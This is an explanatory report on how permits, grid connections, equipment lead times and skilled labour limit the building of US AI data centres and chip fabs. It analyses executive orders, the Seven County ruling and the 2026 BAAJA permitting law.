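# Permits, power and skilled trades as limits on building AI data centres and chip fabs

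## What must be approved, powered and built before an AI data centre can run?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house and power the chips companies use to train and run AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a small city, and engineers measure their demand in gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 megawatts). Before a data centre can run, its developer needs permits from several levels of government, a supply of electricity, a large amount of specialised equipment and enough skilled workers to build the site. Permitting reform means laws and orders meant to speed up permits, for instance by setting deadlines, exempting projects from review or limiting lawsuits. Governments that want more computing power have adopted such reforms, which will help only if permits are what is delaying projects.

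National AI strategies depend on these sites to house and power the chips. *Build AI in America* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028, and that a single frontier training run will by then occupy a 5 GW site. Anthropic uses computing power and has an interest in getting it sooner. Such forecasts have also varied widely, and the same document cites a 2023 projection of 14 to 19 GW for the whole world in 2028 and a later one of 117 GW. Growth so far is easier to observe than to forecast, and Epoch AI's research collection *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permit records, shows the record for power capacity at one site doubling every ten months since mid-2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), written for legislators, says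 developers may build abroad if the United States cannot supply the electricity. President Biden in January 2025 and President Trump in July 2025 both signed executive orders to speed up the building of AI data centres.

### One site, four tracks

A developer who wants to build an AI data centre on private farmland at the edge of an American town first secures the land, often with an option to buy it later at an agreed price. These projects can be large. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Project Bolt, a proposal in Pennsylvania, would have 18 buildings on 700 acres and cost $15 billion. The developer then has to arrange approvals, electricity, equipment and construction labour. Each has its own queue and gatekeepers, and the data centre can't run until all four are in place.

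### Approvals, by who grants them

No single American permit covers an AI data centre. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), which accompanied the Biden order, notes that the federal government does not expressly regulate such sites. Developers must instead comply with general laws on land, air, water and energy, and most of the officials who apply them work for states, counties and cities.

Local zoning usually comes first. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Data Centers* page describes the sequence in that state. The county's zoning map determines where a data centre may go. If the map does not allow one on the site, the county may change the map, or the developer may have to apply for a special exception or a conditional use permit. The county then often holds public hearings. The site plan follows, fixing the position of buildings, roads and drains. Building permits come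 next, with inspections before anyone may occupy the halls. Zoning carries more risk than the later steps because a county board is free to refuse a rezoning, while a building department mostly checks drawings against a code. A deadline may speed up the board's decision, but the board can still refuse.

| Who grants it | Approval | When a site needs it | White House estimate of time |
|---|---|---|---|
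| County or city | Zoning, or a rezoning or conditional use permit | On private land, in most places | Varies widely; can take years |
| County or city | Site plan and building permits | On private land, in most places | Varies widely |
| State or local air agency | New Source Review permit, before construction | For generators or turbines above emission thresholds | None |
| State or local air agency | Title V operating permit | For major sources of air pollution | None |
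| State water agency, or the federal one where the state has no authority | Discharge permit | For stormwater, cooling water or other waste that reaches protected waters | None |
| State utility regulator or siting board | Approval of power plants and transmission lines | Where the site needs new ones | About 4 years on average to build a line |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | Wetlands permit | Where builders put fill into wetlands or streams | About 1.5 to 2 years |
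| Federal land agency | Lease or right of way | Where the site, its power plant or its line uses federal land | About 4 years on average if the agency must write an environmental impact statement |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Pipeline certificate or hydropower licence | For interstate gas pipelines and privately owned dams | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor licence | For new, expanded or restarted reactors | None |

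Of the state permits, the air permit causes the most work, because a data centre keeps rows of diesel generators for when the grid fails. These engines seldom run, so regulators usually treat them as a minor source of pollution and review them less strictly. Many sites have needed no New Source Review air permit. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service counted 184 existing permits of this kind and 21 applications among them. When a very large site's generators begin to resemble a power station in capacity or running time, agencies apply stricter technology standards and ask for detailed modelling of the fumes, as the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Data Center Permitting Challenges* (2026) describes. In Quincy, Washington, regulators required a study of diesel health risks across the whole community. A developer can sometimes stay in the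 lighter category by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, summarises the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on this option.

According to the White House, companies can generally seek the main approvals in parallel. Permitting time is therefore closer to the time the slowest approval takes than to the sum of them all, and a reform that halves the time for a wetlands permit doesn't help a developer who is still waiting for county approval. Anthropic notes that the developer must usually hold every approval except the grid connection before construction can begin.

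How much a developer can build before getting an air permit could change. Air rules forbid a developer to begin "actual construction" of an emitting unit without a permit, and lawyers have long argued over whether the concrete pad under a generator counts. The EPA has proposed letting developers put up foundations, utility lines and even buildings before the permit arrives, at their own risk, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. The permit would take just as long, but developers would save time by building while they wait.

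### What brings in federal environmental review

The best-known American permitting law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their proposed actions, and it covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). NEPA applies when there is a "major Federal action", which can include granting a permit, leasing public land or funding a project. Lawyers call this federal involvement the federal nexus. NEPA sets the review procedure but leaves the decision to the agency. A finished review does not approve the project, though the agency may be unable to approve it without one.

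There are three levels of review, and the expected harm decides which applies. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) gives the tests as they stood in March 2026:

- A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has already found to need no individual study. The Department of Energy has one for certain solar projects.
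- An environmental assessment is a shorter document for cases where the agency expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to study further. The US Navy wrote one in 2024 for a project at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California that included a data centre.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, with alternatives, for actions with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect.

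A data centre on private land often meets none of these conditions. The developer in the example gets zoning from the county, an air permit from the state and power from a utility whose lines a state regulator approves. A federal statute requires the air permit, but a state official signs it, so no federal agency has taken an action that NEPA requires it to study. That changes if the builders need to fill a wetland, if the developer takes a federal loan over which an agency keeps enough control, or if the site is on a military base.

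Federal review can also apply to a data centre's power supply when it does not apply to the data centre itself. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, developers plan 4.5 GW of on-site gas turbines, and the pipeline to feed them needs a certificate from FERC. In Utah, Fervo Energy needed approval from the Bureau of Land Management to drill the geothermal wells that will supply Google. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the federal role varies from project to project and that no federal process applies to all of them.

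Some developers may choose federal review. Anthropic recommends that the government lease military and Energy Department land for data centres, because sites there are exempt from state and local zoning. These sites need a NEPA review, but the company thinks the trade-off is worthwhile because the president can speed up a federal agency and has little influence over a county board. This argument assumes that the federal review is faster than the local one it replaces. The federal government's limited influence over local decisions also limits the reach of federal reform. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, affects projects that involve a federal permit, land or money, as The Salt Lake Tribune reported in *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).

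### Electricity

A developer can buy power from the local utility's general supply, contract with a particular power plant that delivers over the grid, or generate power on site (known as behind-the-meter power). Most data centres have so far relied on the grid. A large site that does so must first go through interconnection, which covers the studies, contracts and grid works needed before it is allowed to draw power.

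A data centre of several hundred megawatts or more typically connects to the high-voltage transmission system and counts as a large load, meaning a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. The transmission operator or the utility determines whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra demand without endangering other customers, and what it must add if they cannot. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal standard governed how to run these studies at the end of 2025. The study often leads to new construction. For Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the utility Entergy planned 2.3 GW of new gas turbines, along with new transmission lines at two voltages.

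The best published figures on waiting times for grid connections are for power plants, not data centres. Plants finished between 2000 and 2007 typically took less than two years to go from connection request to commercial operation. For those finished in 2023, the median was five years, the White House reports. Data centres are not in the same queue, but if the utility cannot serve a new site without a new plant, the site must wait until that plant is operating.

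Estimates of how long a new transmission line takes differ widely. The White House paper gives an average of about four years for construction, while Anthropic cites an average of more than ten years for projects since 2005 and blames approvals by state regulators, especially for long interstate lines. The two figures probably measure different things, since Anthropic estimates that physical construction takes 12 months for smaller lines and up to two years for very large ones, or at most a fifth of a ten-year project.

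Developers can avoid some of the wait for grid power by generating electricity on site. Some told the Congressional Research Service's sources that this is quicker than waiting for the utility, and the plans for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, included 360 megawatts of gas turbines. But on-site power brings other delays. Turbines that run all day emit far more than backup diesels and can push the site into the more demanding class of air permit. By Anthropic's figures, a larger gas plant takes two to three years to build, not counting the wait for the turbines. A site can also open in stages, running some of its halls on the power already available.

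### Equipment and labour

Besides computers, a data centre needs equipment to keep them running, including transformers, circuit breakers, switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. Some of this equipment takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Anthropic found that US producers of transformers and circuit breakers quoted lead times of roughly three years in mid-2025. A developer who wants such a transformer in month 36 must order it at the outset, before the county has voted on the zoning and perhaps before the utility has finished its study. Large companies with several sites can take that risk more easily, because they can send the transformer elsewhere if one county refuses the zoning.

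Construction is comparatively quick. Anthropic expected a frontier site to take 18 to 24 months to build, and Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Earthworks, foundations and steel come first and need the same trades as any large warehouse. The later work is different because much of it involves installing electrical and cooling systems. Computing equipment uses roughly half or more of a data centre's electricity and cooling uses another 38 to 40 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Electricians install the electrical systems, and HVAC technicians, who install and maintain heating, ventilation, air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment, install much of the cooling equipment. Both trades do most of their work after the walls and roof are up, and both must finish before engineers can test the halls under load. A shortage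 of either therefore appears near the end, when the developer has spent most of the money but nothing is running yet.

### Critical path and binding constraint

The four tracks run side by side, so the finish date depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which project planners call the critical path. Only shortening this chain brings the finish date forward. Every other step has slack, meaning it can run some weeks or months late without delaying the finish.

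The table illustrates what this means for permits, using round numbers that describe no real site. Permits take 9 months, the grid connection takes 36 and construction takes 18. Builders cannot start until the permits arrive. Months are counted from the developer's first application of any kind.

| Illustrative case | Permits arrive | Building finished | Power arrives | Site runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
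| Developer applies for permits and power together | 9 | 27 | 36 | 36 |
| The same, with permits in half the time | 4.5 | 22.5 | 36 | 36 |
| Utility starts only once permits are in hand | 9 | 27 | 45 | 45 |
| The same, with permits in half the time | 4.5 | 22.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

How much time faster permits save depends on whether the wait for power can begin before they are granted. If it can, halving the permit time doesn't let the data centre start any sooner, because the building is ready in month 22.5 instead of month 27 but has no power until month 36 either way. If every other step has to wait for the permits, halving the permit time saves 4.5 months. The saving is the same if construction also has to wait for the grid, and the total then falls from 63 months to 58.5.

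Shortening one step on the critical path can also make other steps critical. If the utility in the first case halves its time from 36 months to 18, the site runs in month 27. This saves 9 months rather than 18, because permits and construction now take longer than the grid connection. If the developer instead leaves the grid queue and has on-site turbines ready in month 24, the site has to wait for the building, which is finished in month 27. Halving the permit time then saves only 3 months, because the site can't run before the turbines are ready. Permitting reform that saves no time while the grid connection is slow can therefore save time once the connection is faster.

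Complications in real projects mostly make approvals matter more than the first case suggests. The 36 months of waiting for power may include approvals, such as a state regulator's ruling on a transmission line, and speeding those up would shorten the longest chain directly. Developers can legally order transformers or pay for grid works before the zoning vote, but if lenders don't allow it, steps that could run side by side run one after another. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Permitting the AI Buildout* advises clients to align land, utility service, on-site power and permits much earlier than developers traditionally have, which suggests that many have not been working in parallel. Approvals also matter because a project that never gets zoning can't be built at that site.

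For a whole industry, the equivalent is the binding constraint, the shortage or delay that sets the pace of building at a given time. Easing any other constraint changes little. The binding constraint can differ from what holds up any single site. If ten data centres in a region need power and the utility can connect two a year, faster permits may move one developer ahead of another in the line. That developer will truthfully report that the reform saved a year, but the region still gets two data centres a year. The same applies if there are only enough electricians to wire a certain number of halls. Evidence from individual projects can therefore overstate how much a reform adds to a country's total computing capacity, which is the target of a national AI strategy.

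A fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips, also needs land, power, scarce equipment and many of the same trades as a data centre. The Trump order of July 2025 lists semiconductors among the components whose permits agencies should speed up, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. Chipmaking uses toxic gases, acids, solvents and large volumes of very pure water, so regulators must review process emissions, wastewater and chemical storage as well as the usual generators. Public subsidies can lead to a NEPA review even on private land, a problem that Congress addressed for chips in the Building Chips in America Act. If permitting and construction together take longer than the utility needs to connect the fab, cutting a month from permitting lets it open a month sooner, as long as the builders are ready to start.

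## What have US federal reforms changed, and which projects do they reach?

Between January 2025 and December 2026, two presidents, the Supreme Court and Congress changed how the federal government approves large building projects. The presidents' orders deal mainly with federal land and how agencies conduct reviews. The court's ruling and the act of Congress also limit what opponents can achieve by suing. These measures leave zoning to counties and air permits to states, so they affect a data centre on private land mainly through its power supply.

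### The Biden order and its conditions

President Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, offered to lease federal land to companies. Biden directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites for AI data centres and the power plants to run them, and then hold a competition for the leases. Under the order's timetable, construction would start by January 2026 and the sites would reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

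The leases required developers to pay the full cost of building and running their sites, and to add enough new clean generation to match their electricity use. Developers also had to meet labour standards, buy an appropriate share of American-made chips and assess the security risks of the AI models trained there. The clean power condition probably mattered most for speed, because it ruled out ordinary gas turbines as the main supply, and on-site gas is one of the quicker ways around a slow grid connection.

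President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data centre under it, so nobody knows whether the timetable was realistic. The Department of Energy continued its search for sites despite the revocation. It had listed 16 possible sites in April, and in July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

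### The AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14318

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump signed Executive Order 14318 the same day. The plan recommends policies but has no legal force. The order instructs agencies to carry out much of what the plan recommends on permitting. The order applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it also covers the "infrastructure that powers" them, such as transmission lines and gas pipelines.

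Trump told agencies to find existing categorical exclusions that fit these projects and to work on new ones with the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. For a site that needs a federal lease or permit, an exclusion can replace a study of a year or more with a short check. He also set a presumption that federal loans or grants covering less than half of a project's cost do not trigger a NEPA review.

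The order also brings data centre projects into FAST-41, a programme Congress created in 2015. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the programme as having a federal council, a permitting timetable for each project and a public dashboard that tracks changes. Listing a project makes delays visible and makes someone responsible for following up on them, but it doesn't change the legal tests for each permit. The council cannot set a date for a county's zoning vote.

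On wetlands, the plan was more ambitious and suggested exploring a nationwide permit for data centres. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act to approve a whole category of routine work in advance. The one suggested for data centres would fit the size of modern AI sites and require no notice to the Corps before construction. When the Corps renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026, it named data centres among the commercial buildings that one existing permit covers. That permit allows the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, which is small for a campus of several hundred acres. A developer who would fill more than that needs the slower individual permit.

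Trump also directed the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer suitable land, without Biden's clean power condition. Orders like these can change agency practice within months. But the next president can revoke them just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's, so a company planning a site that will run for decades can't rely on them for long.

### The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling

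The Washington Examiner's *NEPA* reports that in late May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for a narrower scope of environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a proposed railway in Utah for carrying crude oil. A lower court had faulted the project's environmental impact statement for its treatment of oil drilling at one end of the journey and refining at the other.

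The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) writes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that, under the ruling, the agency did not have to consider the drilling or the refining, and that courts must give "substantial deference" when judging which effects an agency chose to study and how well it described them. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court acknowledged a "gray area" in defining an agency's action, and let agencies decide how far to consider effects that occur later or in another region.

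The ruling did not concern data centres, but its reasoning could make it easier to supply them with power. If FERC reviews an interstate pipeline that will feed gas turbines at a data centre, opponents will now find it harder to win by arguing that FERC should have studied emissions from the gas wells or the data centre's water use. FERC may still choose to study these effects.

Agencies changed their procedures within weeks. Axios' *Environmental permitting review narrowed in wake of Supreme Court decision* (2025) reported that fewer projects would need reviews and that officials would have less time to identify significant effects. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the new procedures largely returned to the approach of the first Trump administration. They expanded when NEPA does not apply and no longer explicitly mentioned climate change or environmental justice. Reviews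 were therefore already getting lighter before Congress acted, so a new statute would save less time.

### How BAAJA became law

Congress seldom rewrites permitting law. King and colleagues count the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as the last major change. Smaller changes followed in 2015 and 2023, and two larger attempts failed in 2022 and 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) began as a 417-page bill from Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich. Capito introduced it on 30 September 2026.

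The sponsors revised the bill in November and put the new version into an unrelated House tax bill, a common way to save a procedural step. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) added a title on nuclear licensing. Many analyses of BAAJA describe the September version, which differs in some details. The Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Trump signed it on 3 December. Agencies have 180 days, until 1 June 2027, to rewrite their NEPA procedures.

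Support for the law split in an unusual way. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other.

### Lawsuits over environmental reviews

BAAJA changes who can sue over a NEPA review, when they can sue and what a court may order. Joule Post reports that the NEPA changes took effect on signing.

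Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a review, down from up to six years under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies. If a developer receives a federal permit in month 9 of a project, the deadline to sue falls in month 14 instead of month 81. The shorter deadline should make it easier to borrow money, because lenders worry about projects that a court might still stop, but it may not save much time in ordinary cases. Bookbinder opposed the bill but doesn't see the 150-day limit as a serious obstacle, because people who have followed a review can decide whether to sue well within that time and usually file as soon as they can. The cases also now start in the federal court of appeals for the project's region, skipping the district court.

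The rule on remedies probably matters more. Courts could previously cancel a permit that rested on a flawed review, which stopped construction. Under BAAJA a court can only send the review back to the agency, and the permit stays in force while the agency corrects the mistakes. A judge also can't order a temporary halt on NEPA grounds alone. If FERC's study of a gas pipeline leaves out an important effect, the company can keep laying pipe while FERC revises the study, and may finish the pipeline before the revision is done.

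Environmental lawyers object most strongly to this rule. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues that nobody will be able to enforce NEPA without meaningful remedies, especially against officials who act in bad faith. In *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) imagines a two-page impact statement that finds no significant effects from a coal plant in the middle of a disadvantaged neighbourhood. He says the worst that could happen to the agency is that a court tells it to do more work.

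In his earlier memo, however, Bookbinder concedes that this changes less than it seems. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over flawed reviews, because the agency usually reaches the same decision after redoing the study, and *Seven County* made them more reluctant. If he is right, BAAJA removes a risk that had already shrunk, and it will help developers more by making their permits secure than by saving them time.

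Only people who commented on a review may now sue over it, and only about issues they raised themselves. They must also allege "direct harm", a term that Bookbinder says the bill does not define. Until now a challenger could rely on a point that anyone had raised, since the agency had already had a chance to answer it. In Bookbinder's example, if one commenter raises an issue but decides not to sue, another can't take that issue to court, even if the agency's answer reveals a serious problem. This rule will take longer to have an effect because, according to Joule Post, it applies only to projects whose comment period falls after 3 December 2026.

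Opponents can still sue under other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, and a judge can halt a project under them, but BAAJA makes this harder too. For a temporary halt, the challenger must show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, where a "likelihood" used to be enough. Bookbinder says that in a dispute over whether a wetlands permit complies with the Clean Water Act, a court may order the Corps to fix a defect only if the defect presents an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment.

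### Deadlines and the scope of reviews

In 2023 Congress had already given agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment under NEPA and two years to complete an impact statement. BAAJA adds deadlines for the intermediate steps and for the permit decision itself, and an applicant can go to court if the agency misses one. The September version also required senior career officials responsible for a late review to spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and barred the head of the agency from travelling more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished. Bookbinder doubts that these penalties are constitutional. Joule Post reports that the act also shortens consultations about endangered species, which used to run on their own timetable, and links them to the NEPA deadlines.

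A deadline does not give an agency more staff, so officials may meet it by writing a less thorough study. They also have less reason to avoid this now that a court can no longer cancel the permit over the study's flaws.

Other provisions reduce the work of reviewing a project. Agencies may combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the September bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). They may also skip their own study if a state, tribal or other federal review does the same job, and other agencies must accept the lead agency's decision about the level of review. Bookbinder objects that the bill sets no standard for the quality of the state or tribal review. He also criticises a rule that agencies need not consider research published after they announce a review, even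 if someone submits it before the comment deadline.

### Permits that later governments cannot withdraw

BAAJA's "Project Certainty" part protects permits after agencies have granted them. In 2025 the Trump administration halted work on offshore wind farms that already had their federal permits, and a future president could do the same to gas pipelines. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes such political abuse as a threat to all infrastructure and presents the bill's limits on agencies' power as the solution.

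According to Bookbinder, the November text forbids agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a federal permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026, with some exceptions. An agency that wrongly relied on an exception could owe billions of dollars in penalties, so he expects that no agency would try to use one. He considers this the most dangerous part of the act because it could stop agencies from tightening a permit when circumstances change.

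This protection may speed up construction even though it does not speed up permitting, because a developer who trusts a permit to last can order turbines and sign a construction contract as soon as the agency grants it. Besides power projects, the protection covers data centres that hold their own federal authorisation, such as a lease of federal land or a wetlands permit.

### State vetoes over water quality

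When a project needs a federal permit and may discharge into protected waters, section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets the state decide whether the project would meet the state's water quality standards. If the state refuses to certify this, the federal agency can't issue the permit. States have used this power to stop fossil fuel projects, including some that would have passed federal review.

A state that refuses must now show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no change or reasonable condition would bring the project up to standard. Normally, whoever challenges an agency's decision must prove it wrong. Bookbinder points out that BAAJA reverses this only for refusals, so a state's approval is as hard to challenge as before. The two accounts of the rules for energy projects differ. Joule Post says states must decide within nine months on specified gas and transmission projects, while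 Bookbinder says the November text exempts gas pipelines and transmission lines from section 401 except for minor discharges.

The act also doubles the life of nationwide wetlands permits from five years to ten. Developers no longer have to check a long project against new terms halfway through, but the act does not raise the half-acre limit on the permit that covers data centres.

### Federal power over transmission lines

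FERC can approve the whole route of an interstate gas pipeline, but an interstate power line usually needs approval from each state it crosses, and any of them can hold it up. King and colleagues blame the lack of a uniform national process, weak planning requirements and unclear rules on who pays. The years 2021 to 2024 were the slowest for building high-voltage lines since at least 2010.

In 2005, Congress gave FERC a limited power to approve transmission lines. The BAAJA bill extends federal authority. *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, thinks the rules on sharing costs are probably the most important part of the bill. A state has little reason to approve a line if its residents pay for it and people elsewhere get most of the benefit. Harder hopes clearer rules will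 lead to more cooperation.

The November text also covers planning between regions, stronger wires on existing routes and faster grid queues for power plants. Faster queues help data centres only indirectly, and FERC has dealt with large loads in separate orders. Much of the new work falls to FERC, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, sees the main question as how it will prioritise that work.

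King and colleagues modelled the September version of the act against a future without it. They projected that builders would add transmission lines between regions at nearly three times the average rate of the past decade or more, and that companies would build an extra 17 to 249 GW of clean generation by 2040. The top of that range is more than fourteen times the bottom, so the study is much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Even opponents of the act like its transmission provisions. Bookbinder wrote in October that it "significantly improves federal transmission policy", although by November he thought the resulting cut in emissions was too small to justify the rest of the act.

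### Higher charges for data centres

When a utility builds new lines to serve a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers. BAAJA requires utilities to charge data centres more for transmission and to use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. It also contains further protections, the "Ratepayer Protection Floor", which states can choose to adopt. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion from data centres under the September version, $35 billion more than they might under current policy.

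The charges do not shorten the wait for power, but they may change which kind of power developers choose. A site that generates its own electricity and takes little from the grid may have less transmission to pay for, so higher charges could make on-site gas turbines more attractive. The trade press article *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) lists on-site power strategies among the things the act could change. The substitute text also includes a Data Center Community Assistance Program and a section on collecting data about large computing loads.

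### Does the act favour data centres?

Data centres became a main subject of the debate over BAAJA, partly because many voters dislike them. In Heatmap News polling cited in *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centres in their campaign, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap cites.

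Earthjustice warned that the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, said the bill was really about data centres and the energy infrastructure they need. Lavelle (2026), in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, reports that opponents also fear it would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. Their case depends on how data centres get their power. Developers have turned to gas because they can build it sooner than many alternatives, and the bill would make it harder to stop a gas pipeline in court or through a state veto.

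The bill's supporters pointed to the charges. In *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), the climate group Evergreen Action denied that the bill was pro-data-centre. The Institute for Progress said the aim was to make data centres pay for every cost they create. Some supporters said the bill would not help data centres at all.

Heatmap rejects both that last claim and the idea that the bill is an unqualified gift to the industry. This seems right, because the two sides are mostly describing different effects. The charges raise the price of grid power, while the permitting rules may bring some of that power sooner. A developer whose finished halls are waiting for electricity may gain more from an earlier connection than it loses in higher charges, but one that already has enough power would pay more and get little in return.

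### Which projects the reforms reach

More than 4,200 data centres operate in the United States, according to an industry count cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). State and local authorities can still refuse new ones under the federal reforms, and some have banned them altogether. How much a developer gains from BAAJA depends largely on where the electricity will come from. The table applies the general rules to projects from the CRS list. Some of these projects received approvals before the act, so the last column shows which parts of the law are relevant to that kind of project, not how much time the law will save.

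| Project | Power supply | Main approvals for the power | Where BAAJA could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 360 MW of on-site gas turbines | State air permit | Very little, unless builders fill wetlands |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2.3 GW of new gas turbines and two sizes of transmission line | State utility regulator and state air permit | Wetlands permits, and charges for transmission |
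| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 4.5 GW of on-site gas turbines with a new pipeline | State air permit; FERC for the pipeline | Lawsuits, deadlines and state water decisions for the pipeline |
| Energy Transfer, Arizona to Texas | Interstate gas pipeline, partly for data centres | FERC | The same |
| PSEG, Maryland | 67-mile transmission line | State utility regulator | Federal power over lines, if the project qualifies |
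| Google and Fervo Energy, Utah | 500 MW of geothermal power, with room to grow | Bureau of Land Management for drilling | New rules for geothermal projects, and limits on lawsuits |
| Google and NextEra, Iowa | Restart of a 616 MW nuclear plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | New rules for nuclear licensing, and limits on lawsuits |

Data centres on federal land are the main exception, because the site itself needs federal approval. So the lawsuit rules, deadlines and protection of existing permits can apply to the data centre directly. Executive Order 14318 also has its greatest effect on these sites.

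Some parts of the act will also help projects sooner than others. A pipeline company that already holds a federal permit benefits at once, because a court can no longer cancel that permit over a flawed NEPA review. New power lines will take much longer. An interstate line takes about ten years on average, so one that a company begins planning in 2027 will probably come too late for a data centre due to open in 2028.

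## Do environmental reviews and lawsuits slow projects, and do deadlines help?

BAAJA's deadlines and limits on lawsuits will bring power to data centres sooner only if reviews and lawsuits are delaying it. Researchers have measured how long agencies take to write reviews and how long courts take to resolve challenges. Most of the disagreement is about how much earlier projects would have opened without the reviews and lawsuits, which is harder to measure.

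### How long reviews take

The fullest official record is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 impact statements. It measures the time from an agency's notice of intent, which announces the start of a review, to the publication of the final statement.

| Year the agency finished | Share finished within two years | Median time in years |
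|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

The median review time fell by more than a third in five years. Averages are higher because a few very slow reviews raise them. Across the whole period, agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

These durations include time when nobody was working on the review. Work can stop because of the agency, the developer or Congress. Agencies kept no consistent records of these pauses, so the Council on Environmental Quality could not subtract them. The data also combine reviews of power lines and pipelines with reviews of regulations and public land management plans.

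Environmental assessments are much quicker, though nobody has government-wide figures. Assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because that sample leaves out assessments still unfinished at the end of 2023.

### Where the White House's 4.5 years comes from

When Trump signed BAAJA, the White House said that permitting reviews for energy projects take about 4.5 years and that the law could cut this to as little as two to three years (AiSeek, *Trump signs BAAJA, targeting energy reviews that take about 4.5 years*, 2026). John Dabbar of the National Petroleum Council gave a similar figure of four to five years for reviews (Mackie, *Permitting Reform Needed As Energy, Data Center Demand Surges*, 2026).

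The White House figure probably comes from its own Council on Environmental Quality (2018), which examined 1,161 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2017. Reviews took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the record of decision, the document that announces the agency's decision. If this is the source, the figure measures review time, which is easy to confuse with the five years that new power plants typically wait between requesting a grid connection and starting operation.

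The 4.5-year average is a misleading description of energy reviews today. It covers every kind of federal project and plan, and half of the statements took 3.6 years or less. It is also out of date. For 2021 to 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality reports an average of 3.8 years to the record of decision and a median of 2.5. The typical impact statement therefore already takes about as long as the White House hopes it will under BAAJA, so the law can help most with the minority of reviews that are slow.

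Solar and wind projects have also been quicker than the general average. Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster* gives averages of 26 months for solar and 43 months for wind, compared with 54 months (the same 4.5 years) for all project types.

### How long lawsuits last

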